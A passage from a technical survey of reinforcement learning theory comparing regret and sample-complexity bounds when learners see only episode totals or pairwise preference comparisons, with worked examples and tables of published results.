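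Regression on past totals no longer works, because there is no fixed r to estimate. The usual remedy is to estimate each episode's losses from that episode alone, dividing what the learner saw by the probability of seeing it so that the estimate is right on average. But a learner that doesn't know the transitions can't compute that probability. Cohen and colleagues recast the problem as a "distorted" linear bandit, in which the learner picks a vector of planned visit frequencies but gets a slightly different one. The remaining error in the estimated transitions limits the distortion. Their algorithm re-estimates the transitions whenever visits to some combination of step, state and action have doubled, which happens at most about 2HSA log K times.

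The regret grows as √K, the best possible rate in the number of episodes K, but the other factors are very large. Lancewicki and Mansour (2025), in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, give the bound as H⁵S⁶A^(5/2)√K. Regret can never exceed HK, and with ten states (S), two actions (A) and ten steps per episode (H), the bound falls below HK only after about 3 × 10²¹ episodes.

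### Too many states to count

Every bound so far grows with S, the number of states, so none is useful when there are too many states to visit. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Cassel, Luo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that d known features describe each state-action pair, and that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. Mean rewards are again fixed, so the learner can go back to using regression. It joins the features from all H steps into one vector of length dH and regresses each episode's total reward on that vector.

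Planning is harder because the estimated transition "probabilities" can be negative or add up to more than 1, and errors can grow exponentially as the learner works backwards through the steps. With per-step feedback, the standard fix is to clip every estimated value to between 0 and H. When only the total reward is seen, this would bias the random noise that drives exploration, because the noise is correlated across steps and its errors have to cancel. Cassel and colleagues instead clip to a much wider range, symmetric around zero, and prove that this is enough.

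They also draw several noise vectors per episode instead of one, and follow the policy with the highest estimated value. A single draw makes the estimate of the best policy optimistic with probability at least 1/9. With 40 independent draws, the chance that none does is below 1%, so the analysis can proceed as for an optimistic algorithm. The regret is √(d⁵H⁷K), regardless of the number of states. For small tabular problems, Lancewicki and Mansour report that the approach gives regret of H^(7/2)S²A^(3/2)√K. The bound of Efroni and colleagues becomes the same when rewards and transitions may differ from step to step, so the approach is more general but does not improve the rate.

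### Crediting every step with the whole total

Lancewicki and Mansour found a way to avoid regression altogether. Standard algorithms choose actions using the Q-function, the average reward or loss from the current step onwards after taking action a in state s. A learner that sees only totals can't observe this quantity directly. Lancewicki and Mansour replace it with the U-function, which is the average total over the *whole* episode, given that the learner takes action a in state s at step h. The two differ by whatever the learner accumulated before step h. An action can't affect the past, so once the state is fixed this difference is the same for all actions, and

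U(s, a) − U(s, b) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

The learner can therefore credit every action with the full total of its episode and still rank the actions in each state correctly.

In the ten-room chain, suppose the learner flips a coin to choose a lever in every room. Episodes in which it pulled the rewarding lever in room 3 have an average total of 5.5, and the others average 4.5. The difference of 1 is exactly the lever's value, even though the learner never subtracts the rewards from the other nine rooms. Those rooms add noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, so after 36 episodes the difference is about two standard errors. The same 36 episodes provide estimates for all ten rooms. Regression needs fewer episodes here because it accounts for the other levers, but it requires the rewards to stay fixed.

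Lancewicki and Mansour's algorithm keeps a probability for each action at every state and step. After each episode it lowers the probabilities of actions with high estimated loss, with a correction that favours rarely visited states. Efroni and colleagues considered a simpler method of this family, REINFORCE, which also weights actions by the episode's total. They warned that without deliberate exploration it can need a number of episodes exponential in H, and conjectured that an exploration bonus would fix this. The success of Lancewicki and Mansour's algorithm supports that conjecture, although the algorithm is not REINFORCE.

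With known transitions, its regret is of order H²√(SAK) + H³√K, and the first term dominates when SA is at least H². This bound grows with √(SA) rather than SA, so learning from totals alone does not require the extra factor of √(SA) in the optimistic linear-bandit bound. Efroni and colleagues had asked whether SA√(HK), the best rate for general linear bandits of this size, was also the best possible with known transitions. It is not when SA exceeds H³, because the newer bound is then smaller.

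With unknown transitions, the regret is H³S√(AK) plus a term that does not grow with K. In the example with ten states, two actions and ten steps, the leading term is smaller than the trivial limit after about two million episodes, compared with 3 × 10²¹ before.

### The remaining price of a sum

Lancewicki and Mansour also prove that with changing losses and known transitions, no algorithm can achieve regret better than H²√(SAK). Per-step feedback allows H√(SAK), so in this setting, seeing only the total multiplies regret by H and the number of episodes needed by H².

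Their proof starts from a problem with one state, in which the learner chooses among A actions at each of H steps and sees only the sum of the losses. This is the ten-room chain with A levers per room. *Tight Bounds for Bandit Combinatorial Optimization* (2017) had already shown that regret here is at least of order H²√(AK), ignoring logarithms. To extend this to S states, Lancewicki and Mansour have the first step send the learner to one of them at random, where it stays for the rest of the episode. Each state has its own copy of the one-state problem and is visited in about K/S episodes. The regret in each state is then about H²√(AK/S), so the total over all S states is about H²√(SAK).

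A rough calculation shows where the extra factor comes from. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in the learner's observations. In K episodes the learner can try each lever about K/A times, so it cannot reliably detect a difference smaller than σ√(A/K). If it misses a difference of that size in all H rooms for K episodes, it loses Hσ√(AK). With per-step feedback σ is a constant, which gives H√(AK), in line with the lower bound that *Top-k Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2019) quotes for learners that see each reward. With only the total, σ can be as large as H if the losses in an episode all rise and fall together, which gives H²√(AK). If the noise is independent from step to step, σ is only about √H, so seeing only the total multiplies regret by about √H instead of H.

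How much harder it is to learn from summed rewards therefore depends heavily on the noise model. The difficulty differs greatly between the first section's two definitions of total-reward feedback, one with independent noise at each step and the other allowing any label between 0 and H with the right average.

Worst-case rates can also be too pessimistic when good and bad actions are easy to tell apart. Ito, Jamieson and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs*, give an algorithm that keeps the √K guarantee when an adversary chooses the losses, but whose regret grows only as log K when losses come from a fixed distribution. With known transitions, the regret is of order Σ log K / Δ(s, a), where Δ(s, a) is how much worse action a is than the best action in state s, and the sum runs over all the wrong actions. They prove a lower bound of the same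 form, but it counts only states that the best policy can reach. Their losses are scaled so that the total loss in an episode is at most 1, so each wrong lever in the ten-room chain has Δ = 0.1, and the regret grows in proportion to 100 log K.

The table lists the best worst-case bounds when rewards or losses are at most 1 per step, transitions may change from step to step, and SA is at least H². It leaves out logarithms and terms that don't grow with K.

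| Problem | Per-step feedback | Totals, lower bound | Totals, upper bound | Gap for totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing losses, known transitions | H√(SAK), optimal | H²√(SAK) | H²√(SAK) | none |
| Changing losses, unknown transitions | H²S√(AK), best so far | H²√(SAK) | H³S√(AK) | H√S |
| Fixed average rewards, unknown transitions | H^(3/2)√(SAK), optimal | H^(3/2)√(SAK) | H³S√(AK) | H^(3/2)√S |

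The lower bound for totals in the last row is the one for per-step feedback, which carries over because a learner that sees every reward can add them up. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that with per-step feedback the MVP algorithm, which plans with estimated transitions, attains this rate up to logarithms. The best upper bound for totals was designed for changing losses and may well be loose when the average rewards are fixed. The algorithm of Ito and colleagues does not close the gap between the upper and lower bounds. In the same units, its worst-case bound for unknown transitions matches that of Lancewicki and Mansour when there are no more actions than steps, and is larger otherwise.

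Not all of the gap in the second row comes from observing only the summed loss. Lancewicki and Mansour point out that with changing losses and unknown transitions, the optimal rate is unknown even for a learner that observes every loss. The best upper bounds for the two kinds of feedback differ by a factor of H, as they do when the transitions are known.

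## How a yes-or-no comparison weakens the signal as episodes lengthen

Seeing only each episode's total reward, rather than the reward at each step, can multiply the number of episodes a learner needs by a power of the horizon H. A yes-or-no comparison gives even less information, because it replaces two returns with a single answer that may be wrong. When the two returns are nearly equal, the judge's answer is about as useful as a noisy measurement of their difference. The learner gains almost nothing when the returns are far apart, because it could usually have predicted the answer.

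### Fitting rewards to the answers

The standard way to estimate rewards from comparisons is maximum likelihood, which picks the rewards that make the observed answers most probable. For comparison i, let x_i = φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂) be the difference between the two vectors of visit counts. Let y_i be 1 if the judge preferred the first trajectory and 0 otherwise. In the Bradley–Terry model, the first trajectory wins with probability

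p_i = 1/(1 + e^(−z_i)), where z_i = γ x_i · r,

and the log-probability of all the answers together is

ℓ(r) = Σ [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)].

As z_i increases, ln p_i changes at rate 1 − p_i and ln(1 − p_i) at rate −p_i. The gradient of ℓ is therefore

γ Σ (y_i − p_i) x_i,

and the best-fitting rewards make it zero. In the ten-room chain, this condition has a simple meaning. Take all the comparisons in which the two trajectories pulled different levers in room 3. The number of wins for trajectories that pulled the left lever must equal the number that the fitted rewards predict. No formula gives the solution directly, but ℓ is concave, so a standard hill-climbing method finds the maximum.

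For a single pair, the estimated difference in return is again ln(p / (1 − p)) / γ, where p is now the observed share of comparisons that the first trajectory wins. If it wins every comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated difference grows, so the estimate is infinite. This is likely when the true difference is large. With a true difference of 10, the first trajectory has a 96% chance of winning all of 1,000 comparisons.

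Theorists avoid infinite estimates by limiting the rewards in advance. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, consider only reward vectors up to a fixed length, and Zhan and colleagues consider only reward functions with returns between 0 and some r_max. When the judge makes no errors, the estimate is as large as the limit allows, so its size reflects the limit more than the trajectories.

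### The information in one comparison

The curvature of ℓ at its peak determines how precise the estimate is. Differentiating the gradient once more gives −γ² Σ p_i(1 − p_i) x_i x_iᵀ, so each comparison contributes

γ² p(1 − p) x xᵀ.

This is the Fisher information of the comparison. With many comparisons, the inverse of the summed information approximates the covariance of the estimation errors, and no unbiased estimator has a smaller covariance. The factor p(1 − p) is the slope of the logistic function at z, so the information is that slope times the outer product of the count difference with itself, scaled by γ².

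Regression on totals also adds up outer products of counts, but it gives every episode the same weight. A numerical measurement of the return difference with noise variance v would contribute x xᵀ/v. One comparison is therefore worth as much as a measurement with variance

v = 1/(γ² p(1 − p)) = (2 + e^z + e^(−z))/γ².

The second form follows because 1/p = 1 + e^(−z) and 1/(1 − p) = 1 + e^z.

| γ × difference in return | Better trajectory wins | Slope of the link | One over the slope |
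|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,000 |
| 20 | 99.9999998% | 0.000000002 | 485 million |

The flatness constant κ is the largest value in the last column over all differences that can occur. At a difference of 10, the judge prefers the worse trajectory about once in 22,000 comparisons. A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information, and here it contains less than a thousandth of a bit on average.

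### Sharper and duller judges

If each reward is between 0 and 1 and γ = 1, returns can differ by up to H, so κ = 2 + e^H + e^(−H). Each additional step multiplies κ by about 2.7. At H = 100, κ is about 3 × 10⁴³.

Setting γ = 1/H keeps z between −1 and 1, so κ never exceeds 5.1, but the judge's answers become nearly random. If two trajectories differ by 1 in return, the better one wins with a probability of roughly 1/2 + 1/(4H), or 50.25% for a hundred steps. The loss now comes from dividing by γ², which multiplies the variance by H².

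The next table gives the number of times the judge must compare a pair to estimate the difference in return with a standard error of 1. Halving the standard error takes four times as many comparisons.

| True difference in return | γ = 1 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 400 | 40,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 510 | 40,000 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 2.2 million | 51,000 |

The best γ depends on the pair being compared. A judge is most useful for measuring a given difference when γ is about 2.4 divided by that difference, at which point it prefers the better trajectory 92% of the time. If γ is higher, the judge makes too few errors for the learner to estimate the size of the difference, and if γ is lower, it makes so many errors that they obscure the difference.

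With γ = 1/H, a comparison gives as much information as measuring the difference between the two totals with a variance of between 4H² and 5.1H². The noisiest totals that Ren and Xie allow have a variance of H²/4 each, so the difference between two of them has a variance of H²/2. Replacing two such totals with a comparison by this judge raises the variance by a factor of about ten, regardless of the horizon. This fits their result that learning from comparisons has the same dependence on the horizon as learning from totals, up to constants of the preference model. However, those constants can also depend on the horizon, because Ren and Xie let returns reach H, which makes the constant κ exponential in H for a judge with γ = 1.

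### The flatness constant in published bounds

The usual analysis replaces the slope at each comparison with the smallest slope that could occur. The total information is then at least (γ²/κ) Σ x_i x_iᵀ, and the rest of the proof can treat the comparisons as ordinary regression data with more noise. The bound holds for any dataset, but it treats every pair as if it were as uninformative as possible.

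Zhan and colleagues prove that their method needs a number of comparisons proportional to κ²/ε², multiplied by factors for coverage and for the size of the reward class. Fisher information suggests that, with enough data, κ/ε² should be enough. The extra factor of κ comes from the proof's two-step argument. Maximum likelihood estimates the win probabilities with an error of order 1/√N after N comparisons, and dividing by the link's smallest slope gives an error of κ/√N in the return difference. But where the link is flat, the answers hardly vary, so the error in the probability is smaller, at about 1/√(κN). Dividing this by the slope gives an error of √(κ/N) in the return difference.

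The result from Zhu and colleagues also includes the square of the constant. They assume that each reward is a weighted sum of known features, with feature vectors of length at most L and a weight vector of length at most B. Every reward then lies between −LB and LB, so two returns over H steps can differ by as much as 2HLB, which puts the horizon in the exponent.

Jia and colleagues' error bound contains a factor of V_max e^(2V_max), where V_max is the largest possible return. The number of comparisons needed scales with the square of this factor. The factor appears both when the learner first estimates rewards and when it fits a policy directly to the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation.

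The bounds can differ enormously on the same problem. The table applies them to the ten-room chain with γ = 1. For Zhu and colleagues' bound, it uses the form e^(4BR) that Zhan and colleagues quote, where R is the largest length of a trajectory's feature vector. In the chain, B and R are both √10.

| Source of the estimate | Exponential factor in the number of comparisons | Value in the ten-room chain |
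|---|---|---|
| Fisher information, worst pair | e^(r_max) | 2 × 10⁴ |
| Zhan and colleagues | e^(2r_max) | 5 × 10⁸ |
| Zhu and colleagues | e^(4BR) | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Jia and colleagues | e^(4V_max) | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

These factors come from upper bounds, so a larger factor reflects a looser analysis, not a worse learner. Jia and colleagues focus on how well the data must cover the target policy, and accept a larger exponent than Zhan and colleagues for returns in the same range. If returns are at most 1, the factor from Jia and colleagues is only e⁴, or about 55. But a judge with γ = 1 on that scale is equivalent to the duller judge of the previous section, who has γ = 1/H when returns can reach H.

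### Most pairs are better than the worst pair

Suppose a policy that flips a coin in every room generates both trajectories in the ten-room chain. The difference between their returns has a standard deviation of only 2.2, because most of the rooms where one trajectory did better are offset by rooms where the other did. The slope of the link at γ = 1 averages 0.14 over such pairs. The reciprocal of this average is about 7, whereas κ is 22,000. With a hundred rooms the reciprocal is about 18, and it grows roughly as √H. A bound based on κ can therefore be exponentially loose for an ordinary dataset.

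Whether a dataset contains informative pairs depends on how it was collected. Zhan and colleagues allow two different policies to generate the two trajectories. If one policy is an expert and the other a beginner, every pair may have a large difference in return. Jia and colleagues draw both trajectories from the same policy, which guarantees some close pairs. If we divide the range of returns from 0 to H into H intervals of length 1, two independent trajectories from one policy fall into the same interval with probability at least 1/H, so on average at least one pair in H has returns within 1 of each other.

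Comparing close pairs can also help the learner measure large differences. Suppose the goal is to estimate how much the best trajectory in the chain beats the worst, with a standard error of 1 and γ = 1. Comparing the two directly takes 22,000 comparisons. The learner can instead compare trajectories that differ in a single room, using 51 comparisons per room, and add up the ten estimated differences. Each estimate has a variance of about 0.1, so the sum has a variance of about 1, and the total is only 510 comparisons. With twenty rooms, the direct method takes 485 million comparisons and the indirect method about 2,000. In general, the number of comparisons grows as e^H for the direct method and as H² for the indirect one.

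Ranking several trajectories at once may produce close pairs without anyone having to select them. If the returns of K trajectories are spread over a wide range, neighbours in the ranking are closer in return than a random pair. Zhu and colleagues study a judge who ranks K options under the Plackett–Luce model, in which the judge repeatedly picks a favourite from the options that remain. They prove that, with enough data, fitting the whole ranking gives more accurate estimates than splitting it into K(K − 1)/2 separate comparisons. In their simulations with K = 4 and K = 9, the advantage was larger at K = 9.

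### Comparing against an opponent that improves

A learner that chooses its comparisons can look for close pairs, but a rule based only on counts may miss them. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the two actions whose difference in features is least covered by the existing data. Applied to whole trajectories, this rule would favour pairs that differ at many steps, even if one trajectory is so much better that the answer is already clear.

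Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied learning online from totals, take the slope into account in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. In their setting, the learner receives a prompt and produces one response, which a Bradley–Terry judge compares with another response to the same prompt. There are no intermediate states, so a response stands in for a whole trajectory that the learner can select directly. Rewards lie in a range of width R_max.

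Many earlier methods compare the learner's new responses with those of a fixed reference policy, which works badly once the learner is much better than the reference. Suppose the reference response has a reward of 0 and two candidates have rewards of 9 and 10. The candidates beat the reference in 99.988% and 99.995% of comparisons. It takes about 220,000 comparisons to separate these rates by two standard errors. If the judge compares the candidates with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time, so about 15 comparisons are enough.

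Chen and colleagues prove a lemma that identifies when a win rate is a good guide to reward. Let y be the learner's response, y′ the response it is compared with, and y\* the best response. If the reward of y exceeds that of y′ by no more than 1, then

r(y\*) − r(y) ≤ 20 R_max × [P(y\* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

Under this condition, a policy that wins almost as often as the best response must be almost as good. This rules out the problem in the example, where both candidates were so far ahead of the reference that their win rates were nearly the same. If y leads y′ by at most 1, y wins at most 73% of the time, so a much better response can still win noticeably more often.

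Their algorithm, SE-POPO, meets this condition by raising the standard of the opponent in stages:

1. It starts with the reference policy as the opponent.
2. It learns a policy with a high win rate against that opponent. To encourage exploration, it adds a bonus for a high *estimated win rate*, where earlier optimistic methods added one for a high estimated reward.
3. It makes the learned policy the new opponent and repeats.

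If the opponent's reward is far below the best response's, the best response would win nearly every comparison. A policy with a win rate close to this must therefore have a reward well above the opponent's, so each stage raises the reward by at least a constant amount. After about R_max stages, the opponent is good enough for the lemma to apply.

The number of comparisons is of order d × R_max⁷/ε², ignoring logarithms, where d is the dimension of the preference model. R_max⁷ is large, but it is smaller than e^(2R_max) once R_max reaches 7. At R_max = 20, R_max⁷ is about 10⁹ and e^(2R_max) is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

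The theorem assumes that the win probability itself is a linear function of d known features of the two responses, which is a strong assumption for the logistic model. Giving every pair its own feature would always satisfy this assumption, but d would then be about a million in the ten-room chain and would grow exponentially with the number of rooms. Chen and colleagues extend the result to other preference models with a more general measure of complexity. Even so, removing the exponential in the reward range does not by itself guarantee a bound that is polynomial in the horizon. They leave open the extension to several steps.

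They also tested the choice of opponent by training a language model with an existing method. In one version, both responses came from the current model, and in the other, one came from the initial model. After two rounds, both versions won about 87% of the time against the initial model, but the average reward was −3.35 for the first and −4.09 for the second. This matches the theory, since win rates against a weak opponent hide differences in reward. The third round is less clear because the printed average rewards favour the second version, but the accompanying text and a nearly identical run elsewhere in the paper suggest that the table has the two entries swapped.

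### Is the exponential inherent to the Bradley–Terry model?

Jia and colleagues say the exponential dependence on the reward range is a fundamental characteristic of the Bradley–Terry model, not an artefact of their analysis. They cite earlier work with the same dependence, including the papers by Zhu and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues. But the factors in those papers come from upper bounds, which cannot show that an exponential number of comparisons is necessary. The claim is wrong as a statement about the model alone, because the result Chen and colleagues published a month earlier uses the same model of the judge and has no such factor.

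It can still be true of particular problems. Chen and colleagues need only find the best response to each prompt, so the learner never has to know how much better it is than a poor one. With random transitions, the size of a large difference can matter, as in the earlier choice between a safe return of 0 and a gamble with a loss of 10 and a prize of either 11 or 9. At γ = 1, the learner needs about 50,000 comparisons between the prize and the safe outcome to tell with 95% confidence whether the prize is 11 or 9. If the loss is 20 and the prize is either 21 or 19, it needs e¹⁰ times as many, or about a billion. Choosing better pairs cannot help, because there are only three possible trajectories and their returns are all far apart.

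The need for exponentially many comparisons disappears again if the environment also has trajectories with returns of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. The learner can then measure the prize in small steps, as in the chain, and about 8,000 comparisons are enough to decide whether to gamble.

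## Learning online from comparisons

A learner that runs its own trajectories can choose which pairs the judge compares. It also has to explore the environment, because it can only show the judge trajectories it has already run. Exploring takes environment steps, and comparisons take the judge's time. The algorithms below differ mainly in how they divide the work between exploration and comparisons, and in what they assume about the judge.

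### Settling one state at a time

Xu and colleagues avoid most of the credit assignment problem by having the judge compare endings that start from the same state. Suppose first that the learner has a simulator that can start in any state. It finds the best action in each state of the last step, then works backwards. To compare two actions in an earlier state, it tries each one and then follows the policy it has already found for the later steps. Both endings have the same starting state and the same later policy, so only the first action can make one better on average. In the ten-room chain, the learner would find the best action in room 10, then room 9, and so on back to room 1.

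Theorists call the task of finding the best of A options from noisy comparisons a dueling bandit problem. Existing algorithms need about A/η² comparisons to find an option that no other option beats by a margin of more than η. Errors at the H steps add up, so an ε-optimal policy requires a margin of about ε/H in every state. Setting η = ε/H gives H²A/ε² comparisons per state and H²SA/ε² in total, where S is the number of states across all H steps. Each ending lasts up to H steps, so the total is H³SA/ε² simulator steps. These formulas assume that the best policy's value from any state is at most 1.

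Without a simulator, the learner has to get to a state before it can test actions there. The algorithm for this case, PEPS, also works backwards from the last step, and does the following for each state s:

1. It invents a reward of 1 for reaching s and 0 for everything else, and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on this reward. The learner gets better at reaching s.
2. Whenever an episode arrives at s, the learner takes one of the two actions that the dueling bandit algorithm wants to compare, then follows its current best policy to the end.
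3. After two arrivals, it shows the judge the two endings and passes the answer to the dueling bandit algorithm.
4. When that algorithm has an answer, or the episodes set aside for s run out, it fixes the action in s and moves on.

The first version stops testing a state once it has identified an action within about ε/H of the best. A state that no policy reaches with probability above about ε/S hardly matters, but a state just above that threshold may be reached only once every S/ε episodes. The second version has no accuracy target and keeps testing until the episodes run out. It learns less about states that are hard to reach, where mistakes do less harm, and uses every visit to the other states for testing.

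| | Stops at a target accuracy | Uses every episode |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | H²SA/ε² | HS²A/ε² |
| Environment steps, main term | H³S²A/ε³ | H²S²A/ε² |
| Environment steps, second term | H³S⁴A/ε | H³S⁴A/ε |

Xu and colleagues compare only the main terms, on which the second version needs fewer steps by a factor of H/ε but more comparisons by a factor of S/H. The second term can remove the saving in steps. Suppose there are ten steps with ten states each (so S = 100) and two actions, ignoring constants and logarithms. At ε = 0.1 the second term dominates and both versions need about 2 × 10¹² steps, but the first needs 2 million comparisons and the second 20 million. At ε = 0.001 the second version needs 2 × 10¹⁴ steps instead of 2 × 10¹⁶. The second version therefore saves steps only when ε is below about 1/S, and for larger ε the first version is better.

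Even the first version needs H² times as many comparisons as the lower bound of SA/ε². Xu and colleagues considered this close to optimal because the best upper bound they knew for per-step feedback needed the same number of episodes. If each reward is at most 1/H, the upper and lower bounds for per-step feedback now match at SA/ε² episodes in these units, so their bound for comparisons is H² times what is possible with per-step rewards. The factor of H² comes from requiring a margin of ε/H in every state, and they do not prove that this factor is unavoidable.

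### When the better policy loses

The method requires the better policy to win more often. If one policy's value from a state exceeds another's by Δ, its endings must win with probability at least 1/2 + C₀Δ, for some constant C₀. Xu and colleagues prove that even with an error-free judge, this condition can fail so badly that preferences between policies form a cycle. For example, suppose the first policy's equally likely returns are 2, 4 and 9, the second's are 1, 6 and 8, and the third's are 3, 5 and 7. All three policies have an average return of 5, but the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

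The condition holds if the win probability is a linear function of the difference in return. It also holds if transitions are deterministic and the judge either errs at a constant rate or follows a Bradley–Terry model, even a sharp one. For a Bradley–Terry judge with γ = 1 and returns that can reach H, the better trajectory's advantage over 50% is smallest relative to the difference in return when that difference is H. The advantage there is nearly 1/2, so C₀ is about 1/2 after rescaling returns to lie between 0 and 1. The bound then has no factor of κ and no exponential in H, because the learner only has to identify the better ending, without estimating how much better it is.

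This no longer holds when transitions are random. The earlier policy, which earns 1 in a tenth of its episodes and 0 otherwise, has a higher value than a rival that always earns 0.099 instead of 0.01, but a Bradley–Terry judge with γ = 1 prefers it only 49.9% of the time. More comparisons will make the learner more confident that the rival is better. Choosing the rival loses only 0.001 here, but sharper judges can make such errors larger. Xu and colleagues leave to future work the case where their condition holds only approximately.

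Their experiments used Bradley–Terry judges, one nearly error-free and one with a nearly linear link, on a 4 × 4 grid and on random environments with 20 states. With budgets of two to eight episodes per non-terminal state, PEPS outperformed two earlier methods in both environments. The earlier methods explored almost at random because they first needed good estimates of the Q-function. The problems are small, but the results suggest that PEPS can work even when the judge does not quite fit the theory.

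### One success label per episode

Most other online methods fit a model to the answers instead of settling each state separately. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) studies feedback closely related to comparisons, in which the learner is told only whether the episode succeeded. For instance, a robot folds a pile of clothes and somebody checks the result. A known feature vector φ(τ) of length at most 1 describes each trajectory τ, and the probability of success is the logistic function of w · φ(τ), where w is an unknown weight vector of length at most B. This is the same as a Bradley–Terry comparison with an imaginary trajectory that scores 0.

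However, the learner maximises the probability of success, not the average score, so the best action can depend on the past even if the score is a sum over steps. Suppose the learner can end an episode with a gamble that adds 2 to its score or subtracts 2 with equal probability. Gambling raises the chance of success from 5% to 14% at a score of −3, but lowers it from 95% to 86% at a score of 3. The learner should therefore gamble when it is behind and play safe when it is ahead, even if it is in the same state both times.

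In each episode, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It fits w to all past labels by logistic regression with a small penalty on large weights, and estimates the transitions from observed frequencies.
2. It gives each possible trajectory an optimistic score, made up of the predicted probability of success, a bonus for features it knows little about (the sum of these two is capped at 1), and a further bonus for every rarely visited state-action pair along the way.
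3. It plays the policy with the highest average optimistic score under the estimated transitions, then adds the new label to the data.

Over N episodes with d features, the regret is of order

[H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd) × (d³ + B^(3/2))] × √N,

plus a term that hardly grows with N. Efroni and colleagues had asked for an algorithm that could learn when the label is a nonlinear function of the summed reward, and this is one for the logistic case. With many features, the part with d³ dominates, and the learner needs about κd⁷/ε² episodes. This contains κ to the first power, as the Fisher information suggests it should, but d⁷ is enormous. A separate reward for each combination of step, state and action means d = HSA, so the bound grows as H⁷ before κ comes in, and κ can itself be exponential in B.

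Step 3 may also be very hard to compute, because the bonus depends on the whole trajectory. Chatterji and colleagues give a version that uses dynamic programming. This version requires features that split into per-step parts and an environment in which some policy can explore every direction of the feature space, and its regret grows somewhat faster with N.

### Comparing two candidates for the best policy

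Pacchiano and colleagues replace the imaginary opponent with a second policy that the learner also chooses. Trajectories again have d known features, which need not split into per-step parts, and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. If the learner knows the transitions, it can calculate the average features of any policy. Each round then works as follows:

1. The learner fits the weights to all past comparisons by maximum likelihood and restricts them to a known maximum length W.
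2. It keeps every policy that could still be the best. A policy drops out if some other policy beats it by more than the uncertainty in their estimated difference.
3. From those that remain, it picks the two policies whose difference in average features is the most uncertain.
4. It runs both, asks the judge which trajectory was better and updates its record of which differences it has measured.

Both policies in a pair are candidates for the best, so the learner does not deliberately play a bad policy to gain information. As the list of candidates shrinks, the remaining policies become close in value. If the returns vary little by chance, the comparisons then move towards the steep part of the link, where each answer is most informative. The regret bound does not account for this and uses κ, the worst case, throughout.

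Over T rounds the regret is of order κd√T + BWd√T, where B now limits the length of a trajectory's feature vector. (The formulas given here are from the paper's theorems and differ from those in its abstract.) The numbers of states and actions do not appear explicitly, but in a problem without special structure d is HSA, so the regret still depends on both. The κ term corresponds to κ²d²/ε² comparisons. This grows faster with κ than the κd⁷/ε² of Chatterji and colleagues, but it is smaller unless κ exceeds d⁵, which is 3.2 million for the 20 unknown rewards of the ten-room chain.

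If the transitions are unknown, the learner estimates them and has to widen the list of candidates, so that an error in the estimates does not eliminate the best policy. The regret becomes

κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2) S√(AdT).

For a given d, the number of comparisons now grows with the square of the number of states, even though the judge's answers give no information about transitions. This happens because the algorithm requests a comparison in every round, whether or not the learner needs the answer. The bounds also cover only the number of comparisons, not the amount of computation. The algorithm searches over all pairs of policies that may depend on the whole history, which is infeasible to do directly except in the smallest problems.

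### Turning comparisons back into rewards

Instead of designing a new algorithm for comparisons, the learner could convert the judge's answers into numerical rewards and hand them to an existing one. Wang and colleagues do this with an interface called P2R, which sits between the judge and the learning algorithm:

1. It runs a random policy once and keeps the trajectory as a reference, τ₀.
2. When the algorithm asks for the return of a trajectory τ, the interface checks all the reward functions that still fit the earlier answers. If they nearly agree on R(τ) − R(τ₀), it returns that difference without asking the judge.
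3. If they disagree, it has the judge compare τ with τ₀ m times. It applies the inverse of the link to the share of wins, returns the result, and rules out reward functions that no longer fit.

Every return is too low by R(τ₀), which is the same for all trajectories and does not affect the ranking of policies.

In the proof, if the judge answers m times, the share of wins is within about 1/√m of the true probability. Inverting the link multiplies this error by at most 1/α, where α is the link's smallest slope (so 1/α is κ when γ = 1). A large enough m therefore makes every label as accurate as the algorithm needs.

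The other part limits how many trajectories need this treatment. The interface issues a query only when the earlier answers leave the return of τ uncertain, and this can happen only a limited number of times before the answers determine the returns of all the other trajectories. The eluder dimension, d_R, measures the length of the longest sequence of trajectories in which each return is still uncertain given the earlier ones. For rewards that are linear in d features, it is about d. In the chain, ten well-chosen trajectories besides the reference are enough to predict the returns of the remaining 1,013.

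If the algorithm still finds an ε-optimal policy when every label is off by up to g, it needs about d_R²/(α²g²) comparisons in total. It needs the same number of episodes as before. Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences may be no harder than standard reinforcement learning.

For comparisons of whole trajectories, that conclusion depends on what counts as standard. In their result for small state spaces, the algorithm needs the usual H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons, but the judge compares single state-action pairs, so the algorithm receives a reward after every step. When the judge compares whole trajectories, the algorithm receives only one number per episode, the total reward. P2R needs no more episodes than learning from totals does, but learning from totals may already take more episodes than learning from per-step rewards, and P2R would need those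 extra episodes too.

We also can't plug in just any algorithm that learns from total rewards. Wang and colleagues' proof that tabular algorithms tolerate small errors treats the wrong rewards as a slightly different set of per-step rewards, which the algorithm can then optimise. This argument doesn't generally carry over to whole trajectories, because an error in a trajectory's return generally does not split into per-step errors. Their fallback works for any algorithm that can learn from labels that are right only on average, but it tolerates errors only up to one over the number of episodes. If the number of episodes grows as 1/ε², the number of comparisons then grows as 1/ε⁴.

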